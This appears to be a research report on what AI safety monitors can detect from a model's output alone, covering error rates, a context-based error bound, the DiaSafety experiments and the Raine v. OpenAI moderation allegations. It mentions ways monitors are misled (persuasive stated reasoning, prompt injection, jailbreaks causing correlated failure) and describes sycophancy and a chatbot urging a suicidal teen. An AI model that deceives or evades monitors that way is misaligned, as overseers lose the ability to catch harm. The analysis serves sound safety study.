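# What a monitor that sees only an AI model's output can and cannot detect

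## What an output-only monitor is and what it could detect at best

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. In a chatbot, its output is a reply to the user. In an agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, the output can also include files and tool calls, which are requests for software to carry out an action, such as running a command. The rest of the conversation is the model's context: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), the user's messages, earlier replies, the results of earlier tool calls, and any reasoning the model wrote down before answering.

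Companies that deploy such models often add a monitor, a second model or program that judges the output and can flag or block it. Many monitors are guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis with the chip maker NVIDIA, describes the usual layout, in which an input guard screens the prompt before the main model reads it and an output guard screens the reply before the user reads it. Some products run only one of the two. The output guard matters most when an innocent-looking request leads to a harmful answer. Developers differ in how much of the conversation they have the output guard read along with the answer.

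### What the monitor gets to read

An output-only monitor receives the model's output without any of the context. A prompt-only monitor receives only the request, and an exchange classifier evaluates the output together with the conversation that led to it. Monitors can also be given selected parts of an exchange. For example, the action monitor in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code receives the user's side of the conversation but not the agent's. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares monitors that read only the final answer, only the written reasoning, or all messages.

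Researchers' names for these views don't reliably indicate what the monitor read. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines an "output monitor" as a function of both the prompt and the final answer, which this report calls an exchange classifier. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also give the monitor the task along with the solution in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, a test set for language models that act as monitors. Readers can also assume that a monitor saw more than it did. Several of the guard models that Artificial Analysis compared can judge replies, but the test left the reply field empty, so its scores apply only to prompt-only monitoring.

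### Harm in the text and harm in the exchange

Some harm is self-contained, meaning that a reader can recognise it from the output alone. Examples include a threat against a named person, working malware and a leaked card number, all of which are a problem whatever the user asked.

Other harm is context-dependent, meaning that the output is harmful only because of what came before it. "Yes, that is a good option" is fine advice about a train ticket but bad advice to someone who has asked about stopping a prescribed medicine. "About twice that amount" could answer a question about flour or about painkillers. An agent's command to delete a folder may do the cleanup the user wanted or destroy the only copy of the user's work.

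*On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes utterance-level unsafety, where a chatbot's reply is unsafe on its own, from context-sensitive unsafety, where the reply passes as safe on its own but is unsafe in context. An example of the second is "I think so" in reply to a racist claim. The two categories never overlap, because a reply that is unsafe on its own doesn't count as context-sensitive.

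Context can also show that a harmful-looking text is harmless. For example, a user who has received a threatening letter might ask the model to translate it for the police. A monitor that sees only the translation will probably raise a false alarm, because the same words would be harmful if the model had composed them for someone to send.

How much harm a monitor could recognise from the reply alone depends partly on how harm is defined. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents a guard model for replies, labels each reply by its own content and never carries over the prompt's label. Under its scheme, a request for arson techniques is harmful, but a reply that refuses or explains how investigators examine a fire is safe. This policy makes all harm self-contained by definition. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, reports that harm is usually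 evident from the answer in its data, which consist of single requests with single answers. That is plausible for explicit instructions and abusive language, but whether "Yes, that is a good option" is harmful depends on the request.

AutoMonitor-Bench includes examples of sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe. Yang and colleagues kept an example only if the model answered correctly without a hint and switched to the wrong answer once the prompt hinted at it. A monitor that reads only the final answer cannot tell this from an ordinary mistake, because it does not see the hint that makes the answer sycophantic.

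### Counting the errors

A monitor can flag a harmful output (a true positive, TP) or let it through (a false negative, FN). It can also flag a harmless output (a false positive, FP) or let it through (a true negative, TN). Yang and colleagues compute two rates from these counts:

miss rate = FN / (TP + FN)

false-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)

The miss rate is the share of harmful outputs that the monitor does not flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that it does. Yang and colleagues found a trade-off between the two across most of the 22 models they tested. Recall is one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, TP / (TP + FP), where TP is the number of harmful outputs flagged and FP is the number of harmless outputs flagged. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which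 is low when either is low.

These measures need a yes-or-no verdict, but many monitors produce a score that the operator compares with a threshold. AUPRC covers all thresholds by measuring the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1, and random scores have an AUPRC of roughly the share of harmful cases in the test set. An AUPRC of 0.07 is therefore very poor on a balanced test but may be respectable when one case in a thousand is harmful.

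Two studies report recall and precision for monitoring that reads only the prompt. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) evaluated a rule that sent a reply for review whenever its prompt's risk score was above zero. Recall was 0.773 and precision 0.128, so about seven in eight of the selected replies were harmless, and the rule missed all 32 harmful replies to prompts that had scored zero. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports a recall of 0.731 and a precision of 0.052 for the guard model Llama Guard 3 when it reads the prompt alone. The prompt does carry some information about how the exchange will turn out, since further training raised another model's prompt-only AUPRC in that study from 0.06 to 0.51.

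Precision also depends on how common harm is. Suppose a monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate searches for messages that show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages do, which is 500 in a million. (These messages call for care and aren't harmful outputs, but the arithmetic is the same.) The monitor finds 475 of the 500, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,500 messages, or 9,995. Fewer than one in twenty of its 10,470 flags are correct. On a test set where half the messages show such signs, about 99% of its flags would be correct.

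| Measure | Half of a million cases harmful | 500 in a million harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 5% | 5% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 1% |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 99% | 4.5% |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.09 |

Axelsson (1999) described the same problem in computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. His example is a small site that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from real intrusions. Even if an alarm catches every intrusion, its false-alarm rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a system more than the detection rate does, because staff soon learn to ignore an alarm that is mostly wrong. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies the same base-rate correction to AI monitors, recomputing precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) for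 traffic in which 8% of cases are bad. Precision then fell below 50% for two of the models tested, and no model combined a miss rate of at most 25% with a precision of at least 70%.

Precision, F1 and AUPRC therefore do not carry over from one test set to another, because the share of positive cases differs. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, are toxic, compared with 44% (200 of 450) in XSTest, a hand-built set. In AutoMonitor-Bench, exactly half of the cases are misbehaviour. Miss rates and false-alarm rates carry over better, but they also depend on how hard the cases are.

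### The lowest possible error

Write y for the output, x for the context and H for the label, with H = 1 for harmful and H = 0 for harmless. Imagine a monitor that knows all the probabilities exactly. Given y, it picks the more probable label, and it is wrong with the probability of the other one. Averaged over all outputs, its error is

E[min(P(H=1|y), P(H=0|y))].

This figure is the Bayes error. No output-only monitor can have a lower error rate, however large or well trained it is. For a monitor that also reads the context, the Bayes error is E[min(P(H=1|x,y), P(H=0|x,y))], which is never higher than the output-only figure.

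The proof is short. Collect every occurrence of one particular output and sort the occurrences into piles by context. Without the context, the monitor must give the whole collection one verdict. With it, the monitor may choose a verdict for each pile, and if that brings no advantage it can still give every pile the verdict it would have given before. In symbols, for two piles with a₁ and a₂ harmful cases and b₁ and b₂ harmless ones,

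min(a₁ + a₂, b₁ + b₂) ≥ min(a₁, b₁) + min(a₂, b₂).

*Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, 2012) works through this step for diagnosing a disease in sheep, where the extra information is one more symptom.

*Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (Xu and Raginsky, 2020) proves the result for any loss function, so it still holds when an operator considers a miss far worse than a false alarm. The paper also shows that a monitor gains nothing by randomising its verdicts. The idea behind the result has a long history in philosophy. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces this idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

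Suppose a chatbot gives the identical reply, "Yes, that is a good option", 1,000 times, and the question makes it harmful in 30 of them. An output-only monitor has the same evidence every time. If it allows every reply, it misses all 30 harmful cases. If it blocks every reply, it wrongly blocks 970. If it blocks at random half the time, it can expect to miss 15 harmful cases and wrongly block 485 harmless ones. It can expect the fewest errors, 30, by allowing every reply. An ideal monitor that also reads the questions makes no errors, provided the question settles whether the reply is harmful.

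Giving the monitor some of the context removes some of its errors. Suppose the monitor is told only whether the question was about medicine. Forty of the questions were, and 28 of the replies to those were harmful. Only 2 of the other 960 replies were harmful. The best policy is now to block the 40 replies to medical questions and pass the rest. This blocks 12 harmless replies and misses 2 harmful ones, so it makes 14 errors instead of 30.

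Weighting the errors can change the ideal output-only monitor's policy, but it doesn't eliminate the errors. If the operator regards one miss as equal to 50 wrongful blocks, passing everything is as bad as 1,500 wrongful blocks, while blocking everything causes 970, so the ideal monitor blocks the reply every time. It switches from passing to blocking at a weight of a little over 32. A monitor that reads the questions makes no errors at either weight.

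*On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019), a paper about degraded images, proves that losing information leaves the lowest possible error unchanged only if it never merges a case that is more likely positive with one that is more likely negative. For a monitor, hiding the context leaves that error unchanged when no output occurs both in a context that makes it probably harmful and in one that makes it probably harmless. Self-contained harm meets this condition. Short, all-purpose replies break it most often because they fit so many questions, while a long, specific answer tends to reveal what the user asked.

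Models differ in how much their final answers reveal. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* studies models that pass their input through the same layers several times, and finds that monitors that see only the final answer do much worse than monitors that read the reasoning. In several examples from one model, more passes produced a shorter final answer that no longer explained its link to a hint in the prompt, although the reasoning still did. The examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common this is.

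The theorem lets us compare a view only with a larger view that contains it. Whether the output alone is more useful than the prompt alone depends on the traffic, so no general proof can settle it.

### Ideal monitors and real ones

The bound applies to a monitor with perfect knowledge, and real monitors fall short of that. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* therefore distinguishes the two and studies the gap between them. Pattern recognition researchers knew long before language models that this gap can grow as information is added. Kuncheva and colleagues describe the "peaking phenomenon", in which a classifier gets worse when given more features because it can only estimate probabilities imperfectly from a finite set of examples. Philosophers defend Good's principle, that free information never hurts, in a similar way. On the standard view,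 as Wheeler summarises it in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning.

A real monitor's error is the lowest error possible with what it reads plus the extra error it makes by using that information imperfectly. Removing the context can't lower the first part, but it may lower the second. Removing it helps when it lowers the second part by more than it raises the first. An ideal monitor makes no extra error, so it never benefits from having less context.

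The 1,000 identical replies show why a single error count is a bad way to judge the outcome. An exchange classifier with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 4% would miss 3 harmful replies and wrongly block about 39 harmless ones, for a total of about 42 errors. The output-only monitor that passes everything makes only 30 errors, but it stops none of the 30 harmful replies, while the exchange classifier stops 27.

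Hiding the context from a monitor can help only if the monitor would handle that context badly. The conversation may persuade the monitor, for instance when the model's stated reasoning offers a respectable excuse for a bad action. It may also contain a prompt injection, a set of instructions hidden in material that a model reads, which the monitor may follow. An innocent-sounding request may bias the monitor towards approving a harmful reply, and an alarming one may bias it towards condemning a refusal. *SEA-SafeguardBench* found that the prompt shifted the verdicts of its best guard model. A long conversation may also distract the monitor. The danger is greatest when the same text misleads both the model and the monitor, which is called a correlated failure. A jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model give help it is trained to refuse, could cause this.

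An output-only monitor can also appear to do better in an experiment because the test cases include no harm that depends on context. Seeing the context then wouldn't help a monitor detect harm, and the results don't show what the output-only monitor would miss when context matters.

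## Chatbot replies that are harmful only as answers: the DiaSafety experiments

Researchers studying comment moderation faced the problem of missing context before chatbots became common. Most datasets of abusive comments show each comment alone, both to the people who label it and to the classifiers trained on the labels. Someone who reads only "Keep the hell out" will probably call it rude. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, imagine it as the answer to a question about a film's title, where it is harmless.

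### Comments with and without the parent comment

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, measured how often seeing the preceding comment changes whether readers judge a comment toxic. They took 250 random comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. One group of crowd workers read each comment alone, while a separate group also saw the preceding comment and the discussion's title. The groups disagreed on 13 comments (5.2%), of which nine were judged toxic only with context and four only without it.

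The 5.2% looks small because most comments are harmless however they are read. The group with context found only 16 comments toxic, and the group without context had judged nine of those harmless. Sixteen cases are too few for a reliable miss rate, but the 5.2% clearly understates how much of the toxicity depended on the parent comment.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues then tested whether classifiers benefit from seeing the parent comment. They collected labels for 20,000 more comments, half of them judged in context, and measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. Perspective, a widely used toxicity-scoring service, reached 0.793 on the comment alone and 0.819 with the parent's text joined on, but the difference was not statistically significant. Classifiers designed to use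 the parent comment showed no consistent gain either. However, only 1.5% of the comments judged in context were toxic, which leaves about 30 toxic comments in each test split of 2,000, too few to reliably detect a modest benefit.

Xenos and colleagues repeated the labelling experiment on 10,000 comments. About ten people had already judged each comment alone, and five new people judged it with its parent comment. The majority label stayed the same for 94.7% of comments, close to the earlier result, but the direction of change reversed. When raters saw the parent, the share who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) reports the same direction for tweets, with 81% of label changes going from toxic to non-toxic once annotators saw the earlier tweets. Some of those changes were annotators' mistakes.

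Part of the imbalance in Xenos and colleagues' data probably comes from the unequal numbers of raters. Suppose one reader in twenty would call a certain comment toxic whether or not they saw the parent comment. Ten raters would give at least one toxic vote 40% of the time, and five raters only 23% of the time. So more comments will seem to lose toxicity than to gain it, even if the parent has no effect.

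Whether context more often makes a text seem more toxic or less toxic determines whether an output-only monitor mostly misses toxicity or mostly raises false alarms. How often either error happens also varies with the material. *Calling the Bluff* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which context changed 38.3% of human judgements, and another dataset on which a classifier's recall fell from 60.1% to 25.3% when the abuse depended on what came before.

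Xenos and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether seeing the parent comment would change the raters' verdict. The model read only the comment being rated and reached an AUROC of 0.80. In preliminary tests, adding the parent did not help. A reader who sees only "NO!!" can tell that it is ambiguous, even without the context needed to interpret it. An operator could use such a model to pick out the outputs that need a second check with the context.

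### A test set of replies that pass on their own

Context-dependent cases are too rare to stand out in a random sample, so Sun and colleagues set out to collect only those cases. Their dataset, DiaSafety, contains 11,492 pairs of one message and one reply. The replies in 5,181 of the pairs are unsafe and fall into five categories.

A chatbot can offend the user, for example by replying "Aren't you?" after being called a troll. It can also ignore a risk to the user's health, for example by agreeing with someone who is considering suicide. "Unauthorised expertise" means medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot. "Toxicity agreement" means endorsing a hateful or violent statement, and "biased opinion" covers prejudice that emerges from the exchange, such as calling "the people there" lazy after the user names a country. Sun and colleagues defined a sixth category, taking sides on a sensitive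 topic, but collected no data for it because they considered it too subjective.

Most of the pairs come from Reddit. Others come from public datasets or from two chatbots of the time, DialoGPT and Blenderbot, which Sun and colleagues prompted with messages they had collected. The researchers first removed every reply that the toxicity classifier Detoxify scored above 0.3. Human annotators then judged the remaining replies in two rounds. In the first, they saw only the reply, and only replies they judged safe went on to the second. In the second, they also saw the message and decided whether the reply was safe as an answer to it.

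Sun and colleagues write that the reply-only round covered all replies, but their annotation guidelines describe both rounds for only three categories: offending the user, risk ignorance and biased opinion. For the other two categories, classifiers assigned the safe and unsafe labels. One detected medical advice and the other detected expressions of agreement. Human checks on random samples put their accuracy at 92% and 93%.

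Annotators often disagreed in the three human-labelled categories. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.50 for offending the user, 0.36 for biased opinion and 0.24 for risk ignorance. Even an excellent monitor would not score perfectly against such labels.

### The classifier's scores without the message

Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on 80% of the pairs and tested them on 10%. The classifiers were based on RoBERTa, a small language model often used for sorting text, and labeled each reply as safe or assigned it to one of the five unsafe categories. Some were given both the message and the reply, and others only the reply.

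| Class | F1, message and reply | F1, reply alone | Recall, message and reply | Recall, reply alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 86.8 | 81.2 | 85.9 | 80.0 |
| Offending the user | 85.2 | 63.0 | 88.0 | 76.0 |
| Risk ignorance | 77.2 | 59.2 | 75.5 | 56.4 |
| Unauthorised expertise | 94.5 | 90.9 | 92.5 | 91.4 |
| Toxicity agreement | 94.5 | 80.9 | 94.5 | 85.6 |
| Biased opinion | 66.0 | 48.6 | 71.4 | 42.9 |
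| Average | 84.0 | 70.6 | 84.6 | 72.0 |

Without the user's message, the classifier's precision for offending the user fell from 82.5% to 53.8%, so almost half of the replies it put in this category did not belong there. One would expect this with replies like "Aren't you?", which can be a taunt or a sincere question. For biased opinion, recall fell most, and the classifier missed more than half of these replies or put them in the wrong category.

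Unsafe medical advice was almost as easy to detect from the reply alone as with the user's message included. Sun and colleagues had expected this, because the names of medicines and the language of recommendation appear in the reply. They class the advice as unsafe because it comes from a general-purpose chatbot, and an operator knows whether its product is one without reading any conversation. These replies are also the longest in the dataset, averaging about 27 words against 10 to 13 in the other categories, so they can contain more clues to what the user asked.

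Reply-only classifiers do better than chance because replies contain clues about the questions they answer. A reply that mentions a dose probably followed a question about medicine, and "I agree" is more likely to be harmful in a dataset full of hateful messages than in ordinary conversation. The error bound from the previous section accounts for such clues.

Some of these traces probably come from how Sun and colleagues built the dataset. In two categories, the labels depended on whether a reply gave medical advice or expressed agreement. A reply-only classifier can learn to recognise the wording of advice or agreement, which would explain why it still scored 80.9 on toxicity agreement, even though that category depends on what the reply agrees with. For risk ignorance, Sun and colleagues took candidate safe replies from an existing collection of empathetic answers to posts about mental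 health. If those answers have a recognisable style, a classifier can use it to predict the label. The average of 70.6 may therefore overstate how well a reply-only classifier would find the same kinds of harm in real conversations.

### Joining the message to a toxicity filter

Sun and colleagues also tested existing safety tools on the simpler question of whether a reply was safe. Perspective and Detoxify accept a single piece of text, so the researchers gave them either the reply alone or the message and reply joined. The Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) classifier was designed to read the conversation. The miss and false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from the recall figures that Sun and colleagues report.

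| Monitor and input | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | F1 on unsafe replies | F1 on safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 50.2% | 48.1% | 48.1 | 53.5 |
| Perspective, reply alone | 93.7% | 3.3% | 11.5 | 70.2 |
| Perspective, message joined on | 37.7% | 45.1% | 57.7 | 58.8 |
| Detoxify, reply alone | 94.7% | 2.3% | 9.9 | 70.4 |
| Detoxify, message joined on | 41.5% | 39.8% | 56.9 | 61.7 |
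| BAD, message and reply | 41.7% | 25.5% | 61.8 | 71.1 |
| RoBERTa trained on DiaSafety, message and reply | 14.2% | 14.1% | 84.7 | 86.8 |

Detoxify was bound to miss nearly every harmful reply in the reply-only test, because Sun and colleagues had already used it to remove the replies it scored as toxic. They did not filter with Perspective, but annotators who judged the replies alone had removed much of what it could detect.

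Adding the message to the reply raised Perspective's F1 on unsafe replies from 11.5 to 57.7. Flagging every pair would give an F1 of about 62, since about 45% of DiaSafety's pairs are unsafe. Most of the change was a general increase in flagging, from about 5% of all pairs to roughly half. The extra text did help somewhat in separating unsafe replies from safe ones, as the gap between the shares of each that Perspective flagged grew from 3 percentage points to 17.

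Perspective's score probably improved because it was reacting to toxic messages. A filter that scores a racist message and its reply as one text will tend to flag the pair whether the reply endorses the racist claim or condemns it. The toxicity-agreement category contains 1,765 safe replies and 1,445 unsafe ones. Sun and colleagues also attribute the improvement to toxic and biased content in the messages. They report no run on the messages alone, which would have shown how much of the 57.7 came from the message rather than from its relation to the reply.

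Even BAD, which was designed for conversations, missed about 42% of the unsafe replies. Sun and colleagues suspect that many unsafe replies in the training data of such classifiers were recognisable on their own, so training did little to teach them how a reply relates to its message. Training on DiaSafety itself helped far more, raising Detoxify's F1, averaged over safe and unsafe replies, from 59.3 to 79.9. RoBERTa, which had no earlier training on toxic text, reached 85.7 after the same training.

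Sun and colleagues concluded that a system should check replies in two steps. Detoxify first checks the reply alone, and the context-reading classifier then checks whatever passes. When they tested this on the largest version of DialoGPT, using messages from DiaSafety as prompts, the first step flagged 6.7% of its replies. The second step found context-dependent harm in an average of 33% across the five categories. Some of those will be false alarms, given the classifier's error rate, and DiaSafety contains many provocative messages.

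### The share of such replies in real traffic

None of these percentages measures how often a deployed chatbot gives a reply that is harmful only as an answer. Sun and colleagues found such cases rare on Reddit, partly because moderators had already removed many toxic posts. They therefore searched for keywords, skipped forums known to be friendly and chose prompts likely to provoke unsafe replies. They also used a classifier to pick out probably unsafe cases for the annotators. The 45% share of unsafe replies in DiaSafety results from these choices.

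The missing number matters a great deal to anyone choosing a monitor. Let q be the share of harmful replies whose harm depends on context. Then

overall recall = (1 − q) × recall on self-contained harm + q × recall on context-dependent harm.

Suppose a reply-only filter catches 90% of self-contained harm and 6.3% of context-dependent harm, as Perspective does on DiaSafety. If 5% of the harm depends on context, the filter catches about 86% of the total. If half of it does, the filter catches 48%. DiaSafety can supply an estimate of a filter's recall on context-dependent harm, but not of the share of harm that depends on context.

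Each example in the dataset is also limited to one message and one reply. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) describes an exchange from a 2024 lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot character. The boy asked, "What if I told you I could come home right now?" and the chatbot urged him to do so. The boy's last message alone would not reveal the danger, because only the earlier conversation shows what "home" meant. A test for harm that builds up over many messages would need to include more of the conversation.

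### Detection on DiaSafety since 2025

The classifiers in the 2021 experiments are now outdated, but later monitors have also struggled with DiaSafety. Park and colleagues tested monitors on the parts of it that concern emotional and mental health. Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.588, and their own method, GAUGE, reached 0.670. As the chatbot writes, GAUGE tracks the probability the model assigns to each word in a list of emotional terms, and compares the average pattern with one derived from safe and harmful dialogues in DiaSafety's training set. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a sympathetic "I understand why you feel hopeless" might also score as risky.

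GAUGE's best F1 was 0.642. HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, came close at 0.628, but its AUROC was only 0.508, barely better than chance. A monitor can get scores like HateBERT's by flagging nearly everything when almost half the cases are harmful. Judged by F1 alone, HateBERT would look much better than Llama Guard 3, which scored 0.363.

*AERIC* (2026), published in May 2026, reports somewhat higher scores and has the advantage that the monitor never trained on DiaSafety. It reads the chatbot's hidden states, the internal values that the model computes as it writes each token (a word or part of a word). From these it calculates three scores at each step t. The first, f, estimates whether harmful content is about to begin. The second, c, measures signs of a safe or supportive answer, and the third, r, measures whether the model's state has moved away from its representation of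 the prompt in a direction typical of unsafe answers. The monitor combines them as

g_t = f_t − αc_t + βr_t,

where α and β are fixed weights, and then smooths the result over time. The three scores need only 387 trained parameters between them. Because the hidden states depend on the prompt, AERIC is not an output-only monitor, and the guard models in the comparison received the prompt too.

| Monitor | AUROC on DiaSafety | 95% interval |
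|---|---|---|
| AERIC, reading Gemma-4-E4B | 0.718 | 0.688–0.747 |
| AERIC, reading Qwen3-8B | 0.714 | 0.684–0.743 |
| WildGuard-7B | 0.686 | 0.659–0.712 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.683 | 0.651–0.713 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.490 | 0.456–0.524 |

The intervals for AERIC overlap with those for the two best guard models, so its lead is uncertain. By AUPRC, Qwen3Guard-Stream scored slightly higher than the version of AERIC that reads Qwen3-8B. AERIC has a clearer advantage in speed. In a separate test on harmful prompts, it added 2.3% to the time taken to produce an answer, compared with 79% for Qwen3Guard-Stream and more for the other two. ShieldGemma's chance-level score may reflect its instructions more than its ability. Those instructions covered dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, and none of these categories clearly includes a chatbot giving ordinary medical advice.

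An AUROC of 0.718 means that the monitor rates a safe reply as more harmful than an unsafe one about 28% of the time. This doesn't show that detection has got worse since 2021, because Sun and colleagues reported F1 and trained their classifier on thousands of DiaSafety's own examples, from which it could learn the dataset's particular definition of harm. The 2026 scores show how far general safety training carries over to DiaSafety's categories. They come from small monitors, and *AERIC* did not test a frontier model as a monitor. It also did not run any monitor on the reply alone, so the 2021 ablation remains the more direct evidence on what the message adds.

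In August 2026, Yu and colleagues published a stricter test of whether a classifier uses context. They wrote 60 pairs of dialogues, half in Chinese and half in English. Both dialogues in a pair end with the same message. In one, the speaker is reporting or opposing something harmful, and in the other, the speaker is endorsing it or recruiting for it. A classifier gets credit for a pair only if it judges both dialogues correctly, so one that reads only the last message must score zero.

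Classifiers that read the whole dialogue did almost no better. The best of seven versions judged both dialogues correctly in 2 of the 60 pairs, whereas guessing at random on each dialogue would get about 15 pairs right. Its recall and false-alarm rate imply that it gave both dialogues the same verdict in 46 pairs and got both wrong in the other 12. Yet one version of Yu and colleagues' system had scored an F1 of 0.877 at separating harmful from harmless dialogues on its ordinary test set, which evidently required much less attention to context. Yu and colleagues labeled the 60 pairs themselves, without independent review. Their models also had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger guard models.

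## Harm spread over many messages

Every example in DiaSafety consists of one message and one reply, so a monitor that reads both has all the context. In a longer conversation, the latest prompt and its reply can both look harmless because the message that reveals the danger came much earlier. Suppose a man tells a chatbot on Monday that his former wife has a court order against him and belongs to a local running club. On Thursday he asks when the club meets, and then which parts of its route are unlit. Any new member might ask the same questions, so a monitor that reads one question and its answer at a time has no basis for flagging either exchange.

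The error bound from the first section also applies when the monitor sees v_t = (x_t, y_t), the prompt and reply at step t, instead of only the output. Adding the latest prompt removes only the errors that can be resolved with the information in that prompt.

An operator could compensate for the missing history by scoring each message separately and adding the scores. This can work when a conversation contains many slightly worrying messages, because each one raises the total. It fails when the harm depends on the combination of messages. Suppose one message names the server that holds the only copy of some files, and another names the server that an agent is about to erase. Each message is independently equally likely to name server A or server B, and the files are lost if the names match. The chance of harm is one half given either message alone, whichever server it names.

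Adding the scores of the two messages doesn't help here. Let f be the score for the first message and g the score for the second. The two harmful conversations score f(A) + g(A) and f(B) + g(B), and the two harmless ones score f(A) + g(B) and f(B) + g(A). The two harmful totals have the same sum as the two harmless totals, so no threshold can have both harmful totals above it and both harmless totals below it. A monitor that reads the two messages together makes no errors.

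### The moderation scores in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored each message and uploaded image separately for the probability that it involved self-harm, violence or other categories of harm. The software allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm, a total Fortune (2025) also reported from the original complaint. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%, according to the amended complaint. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

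The complaint alleges that the last image Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, even though it showed his preparations and came after months of messages about suicide. That score would be expected if the software judged the photograph without the conversation, but an image classifier can also fail for other reasons.

The 377 flags point to a different failure, because the software did find something in the individual messages. The complaint alleges that OpenAI could also have analysed patterns across whole conversations, and that its systems never stopped any of Adam's conversations. If so, reading more context would have made little difference unless OpenAI acted on what it found. The total also doesn't separate Adam's messages from ChatGPT's replies, so we can't tell from it how an output-only monitor would have done.

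Counting flags is an easy way to use the history, but a raw count is a crude signal for heavy users. According to the complaint, Adam was having more than 300 chats a day by April. If someone sends 300 harmless messages a day, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate raises about 21 false flags a week. A reviewer would learn more from the rise in flags over time and the 23 scores above 90% than from the total.

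In their complaint, Adam's parents also criticise how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model he used. They cite the safety report, or system card, that OpenAI published with GPT-5, a later model. On their reading, GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests and 73.5% in tests that ran over several turns. These are different tests, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap. But on the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The replies most in need of review may therefore come late in long conversations, where a monitor that reads only one exchange misses the most context.

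In its November 2025 court response, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company blamed misuse of the product and said the complaint quoted the chats selectively. The family's lawyer called the response "disturbing". Outsiders cannot check either account because the chat logs remain under seal.

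The figures for the moderation scores are still one side's allegations, and the case is far from a verdict. A San Francisco judge coordinated it with 12 other suits in January 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the number of suits could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. The litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, the court approved the plaintiffs' leadership team (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

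### Safeguards that read across a conversation

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations selected because they were likely to go wrong. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated graders rated the new GPT-5 91% compliant with the company's policy, compared with 77% for the previous version. These figures measure the models' own replies, not how well a separate monitor would detect harm. They also depend on a contested standard, since clinicians who rated such replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

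Judging a whole conversation or a user's whole week also changes the base rate. OpenAI's estimate was 0.05% for messages but, under a somewhat different definition, 0.15% for users active in a given week who have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With the 95% recall and 1% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, about one in eight flagged users would be flagged correctly, compared with fewer than one in twenty flagged messages. This assumes that a monitor could reach the same error rates on the longer text.

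OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes a safeguard that works across separate conversations. A specially trained model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier messages that bear on a serious risk, and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations when they are relevant. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to make better use of warning signs within a single conversation. It reports these gains in safe responses on its internal tests:

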